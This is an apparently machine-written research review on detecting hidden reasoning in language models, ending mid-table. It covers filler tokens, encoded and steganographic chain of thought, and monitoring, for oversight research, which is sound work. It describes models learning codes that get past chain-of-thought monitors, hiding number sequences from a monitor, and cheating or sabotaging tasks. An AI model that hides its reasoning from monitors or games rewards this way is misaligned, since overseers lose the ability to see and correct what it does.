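# Detecting hidden reasoning in language models by comparing how relevant text looks with how much it changes the answer

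## Hidden reasoning and the proposed warning sign

Large language models can write out reasoning before they answer. Developers and safety researchers read that text, or have a second model read it, to check what a model is doing. Hidden reasoning is computation that helps produce the answer but that a reader of the text would miss. One proposed way to find it is to compare how relevant each piece of text looks to the task with how much the answer changes when someone removes, replaces or rewords that piece. The warning sign is text that looks irrelevant but still affects the answer.

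### How a model writes, and why people read it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the whole sequence so far, meaning the user's question plus everything the model has already written, runs it through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic, and produces one more token. The software adds that token to the sequence and runs the model again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the sequence after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Only the sequence needs to pass from one step to the next. The software also stores intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute them all from the tokens.

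Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down partial results, do some sums mentally and record only the outcome, and perhaps use private abbreviations. An observer would see real but incomplete working on the board, and could misread some of it.

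A written token helps the model in two ways. First, it can hold a result, such as "16:50", that every later step can use. Inside the model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for a single pass therefore has to go through the text at some point. Second, any token adds a little computation, whatever its content, because the model runs its layers at every position and later positions can draw on the results. Tokens that help only in this second way let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't let it do more consecutive steps.

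The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer, and a trace is one complete chain, from question to answer. Researchers first obtained chains of thought with prompts like "let's think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to write long ones, largely by rewarding correct final answers. This training favours text that leads to a right answer, whether or not the text accurately describes how the model got there.

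People monitor the chain of thought because it has often been revealing. Korbak and colleagues note that models have written things like "Let's hack" while cheating on a task or sabotaging it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which compared ways of watching AI agents, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions. One advanced AI agent now typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text to stop it before it causes harm, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

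Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work. Models tend to reason aloud even when they don't need to, and hard enough tasks require it. The second reason is stronger, because a model can't simply stop reasoning aloud on those tasks, but it shows only that the text must contain information the model uses, not that people can read that information. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this gap but expect that people usually can, since models learn to write from human language and tend to use words as people do.

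The argument also applies to fewer tasks than it did. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for the models AISI tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down can also do more of it while writing about something else.

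### Three ways for text to do unseen work

The clearest case of hidden reasoning involves filler tokens, which are text with no information about the problem, such as a row of dots or a count from one to fifty, placed before the answer. Some models answer more accurately with filler than without it. The model can compute at the positions the dots occupy, but the dots don't show what it computes. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes the surface form as "completely unrelated to the computation". It is not settled why filler helps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does not attribute the gain to extra computation alone, because inserting tokens also changes positions and patterns of attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on others.

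In encoded reasoning, the words matter, but their ordinary meaning does not reveal the reasoning. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still compute the sequence correctly, but anyone who read the numbers literally would think it was broken. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways prose could carry a code. Harmless-looking function words could stand for arithmetic operations, or punctuation and spacing could encode digits. Paraphrasing such text can destroy the code while keeping the apparent meaning.

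In steganographic reasoning, a model encodes its reasoning about one task in text that looks like ordinary work on another. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) tested this with a packing puzzle, in which a model tries several ways to fill a bag with weighted items and keeps the best. Which packings to try is largely arbitrary, so the model can encode a binary number in each attempt by including or leaving out the first few items. Over a series of attempts, it can keep a running count unrelated to the puzzle while each line still reads as a reasonable attempt.

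Schulz and colleagues distinguish steganographic reasoning from steganographic messaging, where a model hides a message it already has. Messaging only requires the model to write the code. To reason, it must also read its own code and compute the next step from it, which turns out to be much harder to learn. They write that nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model as of September 2026.

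Papers disagree about what counts as steganographic. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to track a coin through a series of flips and penalised it for writing the words that would normally carry the answer. In successful runs the model switched to letters, such as "R" and "L" for "Heads" and "Tails". Skaf and colleagues call this steganographic because it got past their monitor, a simple search for forbidden strings. Schulz and colleagues would call it encoded but not steganographic, since the letters aren't disguised as something else. The second usage is more helpful here, but Skaf and colleagues are right that text is only ever hidden from a particular monitor, since a person who read the whole trace would probably work out what "R" and "L" meant.

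Post-hoc rationalization is a different failure, in which the model has in effect reached its answer before or early in the reasoning, and the text justifies the answer without affecting it. Liu and colleagues produced it deliberately by putting the correct answer in the prompt and training a model to write out the reasoning anyway. It can also occur unintentionally. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) found that answers were often causally independent of long, strategic-looking chains of thought. A reader overestimates how much post-hoc text affects the answer, whereas with hidden reasoning the reader overlooks text that the answer depends on.

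### Relevance against weight

Both errors come from judging text by how it looks, which suggests measuring its effect as well. The causal weight of a piece of text is how much the model's output changes when someone removes, replaces or rewords it. Its apparent relevance is how much it seems to serve the task, as rated by a reader or a judge (a language model that rates text). Korbak and colleagues suggested a related check in 2025, which is to test whether the tokens a monitor rates as important also stand out in analyses of the model's internals.

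Combining the two measures gives four cases. The sentences in the table are invented and all belong to the same question: if a train leaves at 14:50 and travels for 2 hours 35 minutes, when does it arrive?

| | High causal weight | Low causal weight |
|---|---|---|
| **High apparent relevance** | "Two hours after 14:50 is 16:50, with 35 minutes still to add." Probably ordinary working. | "Adding it up once more, the train arrives at 17:25." The reverse mismatch: a redundant check, or post-hoc rationalization. |
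| **Low apparent relevance** | "Railway stations are lively places." The mismatch: possibly hidden reasoning, possibly something harmless. | "Okay, let me have a look at this." Probably padding. |

Monitoring relies on text in the top left, which looks relevant and changes the answer. Text in the top right looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. It is ambiguous, because a sincere double-check of a correct sum also leaves the answer unchanged. Text in the bottom right is usually padding, but filler tokens that the model needs can end up there too. If a model needs fifty dots to get a problem right, deleting one may make no visible difference, so testing the dots one at a time could miss their combined effect.

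The bottom left is the warning sign, but only if the examiner rates relevance to the same output whose change is measured. In the packing puzzle, altering one early attempt at filling the bag makes the hidden count come out wrong but leaves the best packing unchanged. If both scores refer to the puzzle, the altered line is relevant and has little weight, so it falls at the top right. If the examiner rates relevance to the puzzle but measures the change in the hidden count, the line falls at the top left, with the honest working. It falls at the bottom left, as a mismatch, only when both scores refer to the count.

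Schulz and colleagues could separate the two because they had set both the visible task and the hidden one. Their monitor rated the text for anything that did not serve the visible task, and they scored the hidden answer separately. Someone overseeing a model in ordinary use does not know which hidden tasks to score. The best available substitute is to choose a worrying outcome, such as a coding agent leaving a security hole in a program, and check whether each passage is relevant to that outcome and whether the passage changes it.

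Even a properly measured mismatch is only a reason to look further, because how a sentence looks is a poor guide to its effect on the answer even in models that nobody suspects of hiding anything. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem, where a model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in sentences that read almost alike. The first time, it raised a possible error in the problem setup, and the chance that it would reach its eventual (correct) answer did not change. The second time, it questioned the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

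Influential sentences also don't have to contain any of the calculation. According to *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which reasoning steps matter, they are typically the ones that make a plan or turn back from a failed attempt. A judge looking for arithmetic could easily score "Wait, let me go back" as irrelevant. Measuring how much text changes the answer can also mislead. Liu and colleagues warn that removing text, or replacing it with something unrelated, may give the model input unlike the text it was trained on, and that this alone can distort the result. Even when a mismatch does come from hidden computation, the computation may not be disguised as something else, for example when the text is only a row of dots.

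### A dull sentence

Suppose someone asks a small model which weekday falls 100 days after a Wednesday, and it writes this (the trace and the figures that follow are invented):

> The question is which weekday comes 100 days after a Wednesday. Weekdays repeat every seven days, so only the remainder matters. Time flies. The answer is Friday.

Friday is correct because 98 days make 14 full weeks and two days are left over, although those two days don't appear in the trace. A researcher has the model finish the trace 100 times with "Time flies." in place and 100 times with it deleted. Each sampled continuation is called a rollout. With the sentence, 94 rollouts end in Friday, compared with 58 without it. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

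The count of 94 against 58 fits several explanations. The remark may have nudged the model towards counting days, in which case it was relevant and the judge missed it. Deleting it may have left an abrupt jump that the model rarely meets in its own writing, so that the edit itself caused the damage. The model may have needed a few more tokens to finish dividing by seven, in which case "Nice weather." would have worked equally well. That would be hidden computation, but not a secret code. The remark may also have encoded the missing remainder, since "Time flies." has two words and the remainder is two. A model that had lost reward for showing its arithmetic might have learned to store numbers in the length of idle remarks, though the match could also be a coincidence.

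## How filler tokens change a model's answers

One explanation for the weekday example was that the model needed a few more tokens before it answered, and that any words would have worked. Researchers can test this by stopping a model from writing out its reasoning, putting dots or consecutive numbers in its place, and checking whether the model gets more questions right. The models they tested in 2023 did no better with this filler. By the end of 2025 many newer models did, and in 2026 researchers were able to read some of the intermediate results from a model's internal states at the dots.

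### The first tests found no gain

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether writing out reasoning improves a model's answers only because each added token allows more computation, regardless of the words used. The researchers replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of "...". These ranged in length from zero to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought the model had written for the same question.

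Filler dots did not raise accuracy on any of eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On two sets accuracy fell slightly, perhaps because long rows of dots were unlike the text in the model's training data. The algebra questions were the fairest test because reasoning raised accuracy there from 28% to 43%, but the dots produced none of that gain. On the other seven sets, reasoning raised accuracy by less than five points or lowered it, so there was little gain for the dots to reproduce.

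*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) reported the same result for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. It was still unclear whether models of this kind could never use filler or had just never learned to.

### Teaching a small model to use dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. Each model receives a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

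A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples. Attention relates positions to each other in pairs, so a small model can't easily check every triple in one pass. Dots provide extra positions for dividing the computation. The model can add the first string to the second at one dot, the first to the third at another, and so on. In the next layer, it compares the sum at each dot with the other strings to find one that would cancel it. At the final position, it checks whether there was a match at any dot.

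The model had four layers and 34 million parameters. With six strings in the list, it learned the puzzle with or without filler dots. With 12 strings, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing, even though the version without dots trained for five times as many steps.

Pfau and colleagues then tested whether the model was using the dots to compute its answers. They froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer with access to fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with 60% of them. This fits the method above, since the model had about twice as many dots as pairs to add. On an easier version of the puzzle, which a model could solve without any dots, 2% of them were enough.

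In a second puzzle, the model counted pairs that cancel out, but the digits were disguised by a code. Only the last token of the input revealed which code it was, so the model couldn't start counting until it had read the whole input. The filler was the disguised input repeated back. Accuracy was 93.6% with filler, 78.7% without it, and 95.1% when the model wrote out its working.

Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. In the 3SUM training data, Pfau and colleagues gave half the examples dots and the other half written pair sums in the same positions. The written sums showed the model what to compute at each position, which researchers call dense supervision. When they trained a model on dots alone, with 14 strings per list, its accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. They also tried written examples closer to human working, where later steps depend on the results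 of earlier ones. In eight of nine runs, what the model learned from these examples didn't carry over to the dots. Chains of thought usually have this dependent structure, and Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

### Why filler can't replace a long calculation

Filler can't provide the consecutive steps that the step-by-step examples need because, as the previous section explained, it only adds parallel computation. This limit applies to models of any size. The blog post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making a model's layers bigger, and a chain of thought to adding more layers.

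Pfau and colleagues state the limit using TC⁰, a class of problems from complexity theory. It contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input, and a total number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each gate takes in any number of yes-or-no signals and checks whether enough of them are yes.

A transformer (the design behind nearly all large language models) that has to answer at once can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Adding filler, say n² dots for an input of n tokens, makes the equivalent circuit bigger, but the circuit's size is still bounded by a power of n and its number of layers stays the same. The model with dots is therefore still limited to TC⁰. A long enough chain of thought can let it solve problems outside TC⁰. Theorists believe that one such problem is working out the final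 order of a few cards after a long series of shuffles.

Filler probably does help within the class. A 3SUM list qualifies if there are three strings in it that together cancel out, which amounts to three nested "there is" conditions, one for each string. Pfau and colleagues argue that, for a list of n items, a model can handle k such conditions with nᵏ filler tokens, one for each combination. Three conditions and 100 items would therefore take a million tokens, although the 3SUM models used only n² because attention handled the third string.

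The limit is looser in practice than it sounds. According to one reply to the blog post, a step that would not normally fit into three layers might fit if the model spread it over many positions, which would leave more layers for the next step. The post itself notes that a model could also work out the second step for every possible result of the first, then discard most of the answers. Some large models have more than 100 layers, enough for a fair number of consecutive steps without writing anything.

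### Newer models gain without special training

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, returned to the original test with more recent models. Greenblatt instructed the models to answer immediately and followed each problem with a line counting from 1 up to as many as 3,000. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, a count to 300 raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.2% to 51.0%. On computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven operations nested in brackets, a count to 100 raised it from 46.8% to 58.7%. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could write out its working, so the gain from filler was only about an eighth of the gain from written reasoning.

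A commenter suggested that the prompt might have improved accuracy by signalling that a correct answer mattered. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then leaving it out. Accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as usual. With filler but no explanation of it, accuracy was 50.4%. The tokens were therefore responsible for the improvement, and it hardly mattered which ones were used. Accuracy was 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use.

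Repeating the problem several times worked at least as well as filler for most models. Repeats contain information about the problem, so they aren't filler in the sense used here, but they may help in a similar way. They slightly helped even Claude 3 Opus, a much older model, so the ability had probably existed for some time before anyone noticed.

Many models didn't benefit. Greenblatt found no clear gain from filler for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1 on either set of problems. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), gained about two points on the competition problems but showed no clear gain on the arithmetic. Filler raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3%, but cut its arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%.

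*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda) reports a similar comparison of 13 models. The problems were arithmetic like Greenblatt's and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included ten solved examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100. The table gives accuracy for nine of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
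|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
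| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

This table omits the study's largest gain, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, because it is misleading. The model ignored the instructions and wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its answers. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those answers, and the remaining ones were probably for easier problems. They could measure the distortion for Opus 4.5 because Anthropic's interface let them start its reply with "Answer:", which prevented it from writing out reasoning. It scored 57.0% on arithmetic with this restriction and 67.4% without it.

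Filler mostly helps on problems that a model sometimes gets right. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, and several models that rarely solved the arithmetic did not improve. The strongest models are therefore hard to test. All 13 models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which AISI found could solve long competition problems without writing any steps. A useful filler test for a model like that would need much harder questions.

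### Position and type of filler

Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points on multiplication when the word "pause" was repeated many times after the question, but only 1.6 points when it was repeated before the question. This difference would be expected if the model uses the filler to work on the problem, because each position can draw only on earlier text, and filler placed before the question has no access to it. When Opus 4.5 wrote the pauses itself, it gained 10.2 points.

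Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi, US states and animal names. Nearly all of them helped Opus 4.5. Their effect on Qwen3-235B was less predictable. On multiplication, the kinds that hurt it most when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when the prompt had five or ten.

A larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-397B, reacted far more strongly. Lists of animals, fruits or colours cut its multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero. It had begun producing very long outputs instead of short answers. A search for irrelevant text with a large effect would wrongly flag these lists as signs of hidden reasoning, when they had only disrupted the format of the answer.

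All of these fillers are easy to spot. Pfau and colleagues point out that a model could instead use filler that describes reasoning unrelated to what it is computing. Such filler would matter more for monitoring, because a reader would have no reason to single it out. Baherwani and colleagues did not test this case, but they list ordinary reasoning text used as filler among the natural extensions of their work.

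### A second task during the same count

Baherwani and colleagues also gave models a hidden condition. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to multiply two numbers but reply "N/A" if the correct product was odd. Opus 4.5 replied "N/A" for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with a count to 100. With the count, its accuracy on the other problems was as good as in the ordinary multiplication test. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder conditions, which depended on the remainder after dividing by 3 or by 7.

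When Qwen3-235B wrote the count first, its accuracy rose from 0% to 98.8% on the odd products but fell from 69.4% to 52.1% on the rest. It seems to have used a shortcut that interfered with the multiplication.

The model could check the odd-number condition from the last digit of each number, without knowing the product, because a product is odd only when both factors are odd. Baherwani and colleagues also stated the condition in the prompt, and they do not claim that filler would help a model evade a monitor in a realistic setting. The experiment still produces a simple form of the mismatch described in the previous section. A count from 1 to 100 looks irrelevant to whether a product is odd, yet removing it changes how often the model acts on that fact, an effect that scoring only the multiplication would miss.

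### Training did not strengthen the effect

If models can use filler without being taught, training might make them better at it. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-235B, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model could choose its own filler, and the reward depended only on the answer.

On multiplication, the model settled on colours, fruits and the NATO phonetic alphabet as filler after about 30 training steps. It also got better at multiplying, but not because of the filler. On 10,000 test problems after training, it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference well within chance. Training it to imitate filler written by Opus 4.5 didn't make filler help either. That filler is the same for every problem, so copying it doesn't teach the model what to compute while writing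 it. In further experiments meant to make the model hide its work on one question inside its reasoning about another, it found other ways to earn the reward.

Pfau and colleagues met the same obstacle. A reward for the right answer doesn't specify which calculation the model should do at each dot.

Other kinds of training have worked better. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks) cites work by Goyal and colleagues in which models improved if special pause tokens were present from the earliest stage of training, while adding them later gave mixed results. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) train models to reason in abstract tokens that have no meaning in human language. These tokens are more flexible than filler because a model can record results in its choice of tokens, which it can't do with a fixed row of dots.

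It is unclear how ordinary models acquired the ability. One possibility, raised in the replies to *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, is that models already compute information before it is asked for. A model that is given a list of capital cities and then asked which country the second one is in has probably retrieved the countries while processing the list. Filler may give the model more tokens over which to do this kind of computation.

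### What the model computes at the dots

Accuracy scores don't measure what happens at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question that require at least one intermediate result that the model doesn't write down. The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
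|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts added | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

Filler tokens changed more of DeepSeek V3's answers on two-fact problems than its small overall gain suggests. With a count as filler, 135 of 1,500 answers (9%) went from wrong to right, while some others went from right to wrong.

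The results for equations are surprising given the earlier tests. Greenblatt found no clear gain for DeepSeek V3 on nested arithmetic, and Baherwani and colleagues found none for Kimi K2.5, a later model. But Brauer and colleagues saw Kimi K2.5 improve from 31% to 46% on equations. Although all of these tasks are arithmetic, the equations need only a few short steps, while the nested expressions have five to seven operations. Perhaps these models run out of layers on the longer problems, and extra positions can't help with that. None of these studies tested this explanation.

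Brauer and colleagues first measured attention to see which positions draw on which. Without filler, the position where DeepSeek V3 produces its answer gives as much as 15.8% of its attention to the question and most of the rest to the instructions and solved examples. With filler, the question's share drops to 3–4% at the same layer, and the filler gets 13% if there are 10 dots or 18% if there are 100. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots. Information that went directly from the question to the answer without filler now largely passes through the dots.

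They used the logit lens to find out what the information was. At every position, a model carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer updates it. Normally the model converts only the last layer's version into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier versions, which gives a rough reading of the words or numbers the model is representing partway through.

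In the tungsten and carbon example, the model has to find 74 and 6 and add them to get 80. Across many such questions, the first number tended to appear at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model got the answer right, the sum then appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing, which means the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them.

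The equations provided a way to check the parallel-computation account. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The computation with filler therefore looked like the model's usual single pass spread over more token positions, which is consistent with the parallel-computation account. However, Brauer and colleagues made this comparison by eye and on only one task.

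### Moving the contents of the dots

A value that researchers can read at a dot may still have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues copied only the intermediate results that the software stores for each dot from one question into another. In one pair, the first question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 and the second asks for Kierkegaard's plus 93, with identical filler text in both.

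The swap pushed the second model run towards the first question's answer. Over 500 pairs with 100 dots, that answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token, and in 13% of pairs the model gave it as its answer. These results suggest that the dots contributed more than general thinking space, because otherwise the swap should have made little difference.

On the equations, it rose from about 236th place to 15th, and the model gave it as its answer in 6.4% of pairs. The swap changed the answer in 34.7% of pairs overall, so it disrupted the calculation more often than it replaced one result with another.

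The effect also depended on particular dots. For sums of two facts with 53 filler positions, the logit lens detected the first number at 12 of the positions. Moving only those 12 had 93% of the effect of moving all 53. Moving the other 41 had little effect and never made the model give the other question's answer.

### Reading hidden values without knowing the answer

Up to this point the researchers knew which values to look for. Someone auditing a model would not, so Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that starts from the internal states alone:

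1. Record the model's internal state at every layer and every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the second half of the layers, and subtract the average over all examples. This removes tokens that appear whatever the question is.
3. Add up the scores for each token across layers and positions, and keep the top 50.
4. Give those 50 tokens to a judge, without the question or the answer, and ask what the model was thinking about.

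They counted the judge as successful when the correct value was among its top two guesses, or, for two facts, when the top two guesses were both numbers. The better of their two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task and model. Without a judge, the correct values were the top two candidates in 35–85% of cases. When they gave the judge the list from a different question, success fell to around 1%, so the judge wasn't just guessing from the type of task.

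The judge added some knowledge of its own. On DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts, it found both numbers in 82.3% of cases. This fell to 36.4% when only the numbers were left in the list, and to 39.2% when the names of elements were left in but random numbers replaced the two correct ones. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge picks from values already in the list, but that doesn't explain how it sometimes found both numbers after they had been removed. It presumably saw words like "uranium" and knew the atomic number. The equations have no such clues, and the judge made almost no difference there. The key value was in the top two in 82.1% of cases without the judge and 82.6% with it.

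The test conditions also favored the method. Brauer and colleagues scored these rates on questions the model had answered correctly. For the sums, the judge was told that the model had been thinking about two specific numbers, which an auditor wouldn't normally know. Each hidden value could be expressed as a short name or number, and the models were not trying to conceal it. A plan or an intention to deceive would be harder to read this way. The method also needs full access to a model's internal states, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as Claude or GPT.

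### Gains that don't depend on the question

One result from Baherwani and colleagues suggests that filler can help even when the model can't use it to work on the problem. They changed attention in Qwen3-235B so that the filler positions could not draw on any earlier text, including the question. On multiplication with no solved examples, accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with an ordinary count as filler, and 60.7% with the count cut off from earlier text. A second set of runs gave the same pattern.

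The model could not have calculated anything about the two numbers at those positions. The answer position could still attend to the question directly, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps through the side effects on position and attention that Baherwani and colleagues warn of. Greenblatt's control doesn't rule this out for Opus 4.5, since it showed only that the tokens have to be present.

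The transplants in DeepSeek V3 suggest the opposite, because the dots there held values specific to each question and those values affected the answer. Both findings can be true if filler does different things in different models or on different tasks. Its role may vary by task even within Qwen3-235B, where information about the answer seemed to build up in the filler on a task that involved counting the variables in a piece of code. Baherwani and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer to that task from the model's internal states. At one late layer, it was right 70% of the time when it read from animal-name filler and 56% of the time when there was no filler.

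Both effects could also operate at once. The transplants show that the contents of the dots influence DeepSeek V3's answers, but not how much of its 18-point gain on single facts comes from them. Cutting its dots off from the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did with Qwen3-235B, would help separate the two effects, because any gain that remained could not come from computation about the question in the dots. Deleting the filler wouldn't separate them, because accuracy would drop in either case.

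## Reasoning encoded in text: what models can and cannot do

A model can store results for later steps in text it chooses, which it can't do in a fixed row of dots, and a code can keep a reader from recognising those results. Experiments since 2025 show that models can learn to hide a message they already have and to reason in a simple code. They have much more trouble reasoning inside text that looks like ordinary work on a different task.

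### What has to fit into one forward pass

A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, which produces one new token. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the three skills differ in how much the model has to do in a single pass:

| | Read the last coded value | Compute the next value | Put it into code | Write sensible cover text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steganographic messaging** | no | no | yes | yes |
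| **Encoded reasoning** | yes | yes | yes | no |
| **Steganographic reasoning** | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose a model keeps a hidden count while explaining a physics problem. To write each new value, it has to recover the current count from its earlier text, update it, and choose words that both encode the new count and make sense as the next part of the explanation. Messaging doesn't require the model to work out the values, because the prompt supplies them all, and encoded reasoning doesn't require it to explain any physics at the same time.

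Schulz and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis because they did not design their experiments to test it. It would explain why a model can learn both simpler skills quickly and still fail to combine them.

### Substitutes for forbidden words

Encoded reasoning can appear without anyone asking for it, as it did in the coin-flip experiment by Skaf and colleagues. They also tried multiplication problems with a list of forbidden strings, which they extended twice, eventually to about 70 strings. After each extension, the model switched to a substitute that wasn't on the list.

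In the coin-flip task, the model might have tracked the coin internally without using the substitute letters it wrote. To test this, Skaf and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a fixed letter for the first flip, regardless of the actual result, and let the model continue. Over 320 problems, accuracy fell from 98% to 56% with one letter and 55% with the other. Accuracy stayed at 98% when they supplied the same opening without a letter, so the interruption did not cause the drop.

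Near-chance accuracy is expected if the model relied on the letters, because a fixed letter is wrong on about half the problems and an error in the first state carries through every later flip. In this report's terms, the letters had high causal weight.

The model did not find this code easily. In the final experiment, only one of three training runs succeeded, and the model learned faster and more reliably when the prompt specified which substitutes to use. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to have been in discovering a code rather than using it.

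Skaf and colleagues also penalised the use of characters' names in a task with stories about what different characters know. The model also began to avoid names it had never seen in training, which suggests it had learned a general habit rather than a list of replacements. The evidence that the replacements carried reasoning is weaker here, because the causal check covered only the coin-flip task. In one sample they classed as encoding, the model treated a name in the question as a typo and answered about a different character.

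Codes for a handful of values are also much easier for models to use than codes for whole sentences. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that prompting did not get any of the open-weight models tried to reason coherently in a simple letter-substitution cipher, so one had to be trained to do it. The trained model got one intermediate step of its questions right 73.5% of the time and the other 83.7% of the time.

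### Hiding a sequence, and hiding a calculation

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested messaging and steganographic reasoning separately, using prompts alone. For messaging, 34 models had to hide a given sequence of numbers in an ordinary answer to an everyday question. Many could barely do it. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 92% of the numbers right in four-digit sequences and the whole sequence right 54% of the time. In 16-digit sequences, it got 29% of the numbers right and never got the whole sequence right.

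Sequences of single digits were much easier, and Opus 4.5 hid eight digits perfectly every time. A monitor that saw only the question and the answer caught about 1% of Opus 4.5's single-digit texts. Average accuracy rose across three versions of Claude Opus, from 43% to 45% to 55%. Some newer GPT models scored lower than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often.

Karpov tested steganographic reasoning on only five models, with arithmetic, equations and mazes as the hidden problems. Each model was given problems it could solve with written reasoning but not by answering immediately. A trial counted as a success if the hidden answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote 400 full stops first. The success rate was 11% or lower in all 18 combinations of model and problem type, and zero in most of them.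 Some models ignored the instruction to hide their reasoning and reasoned openly, some refused, and some produced text that looked coded but decoded to nothing.

Karpov also compared the hidden text directly with the full stops. The table shows how many problems a model solved with one method but not the other.

| Model | Solved only with hidden reasoning | Solved only with filler |
|---|---|---|
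| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
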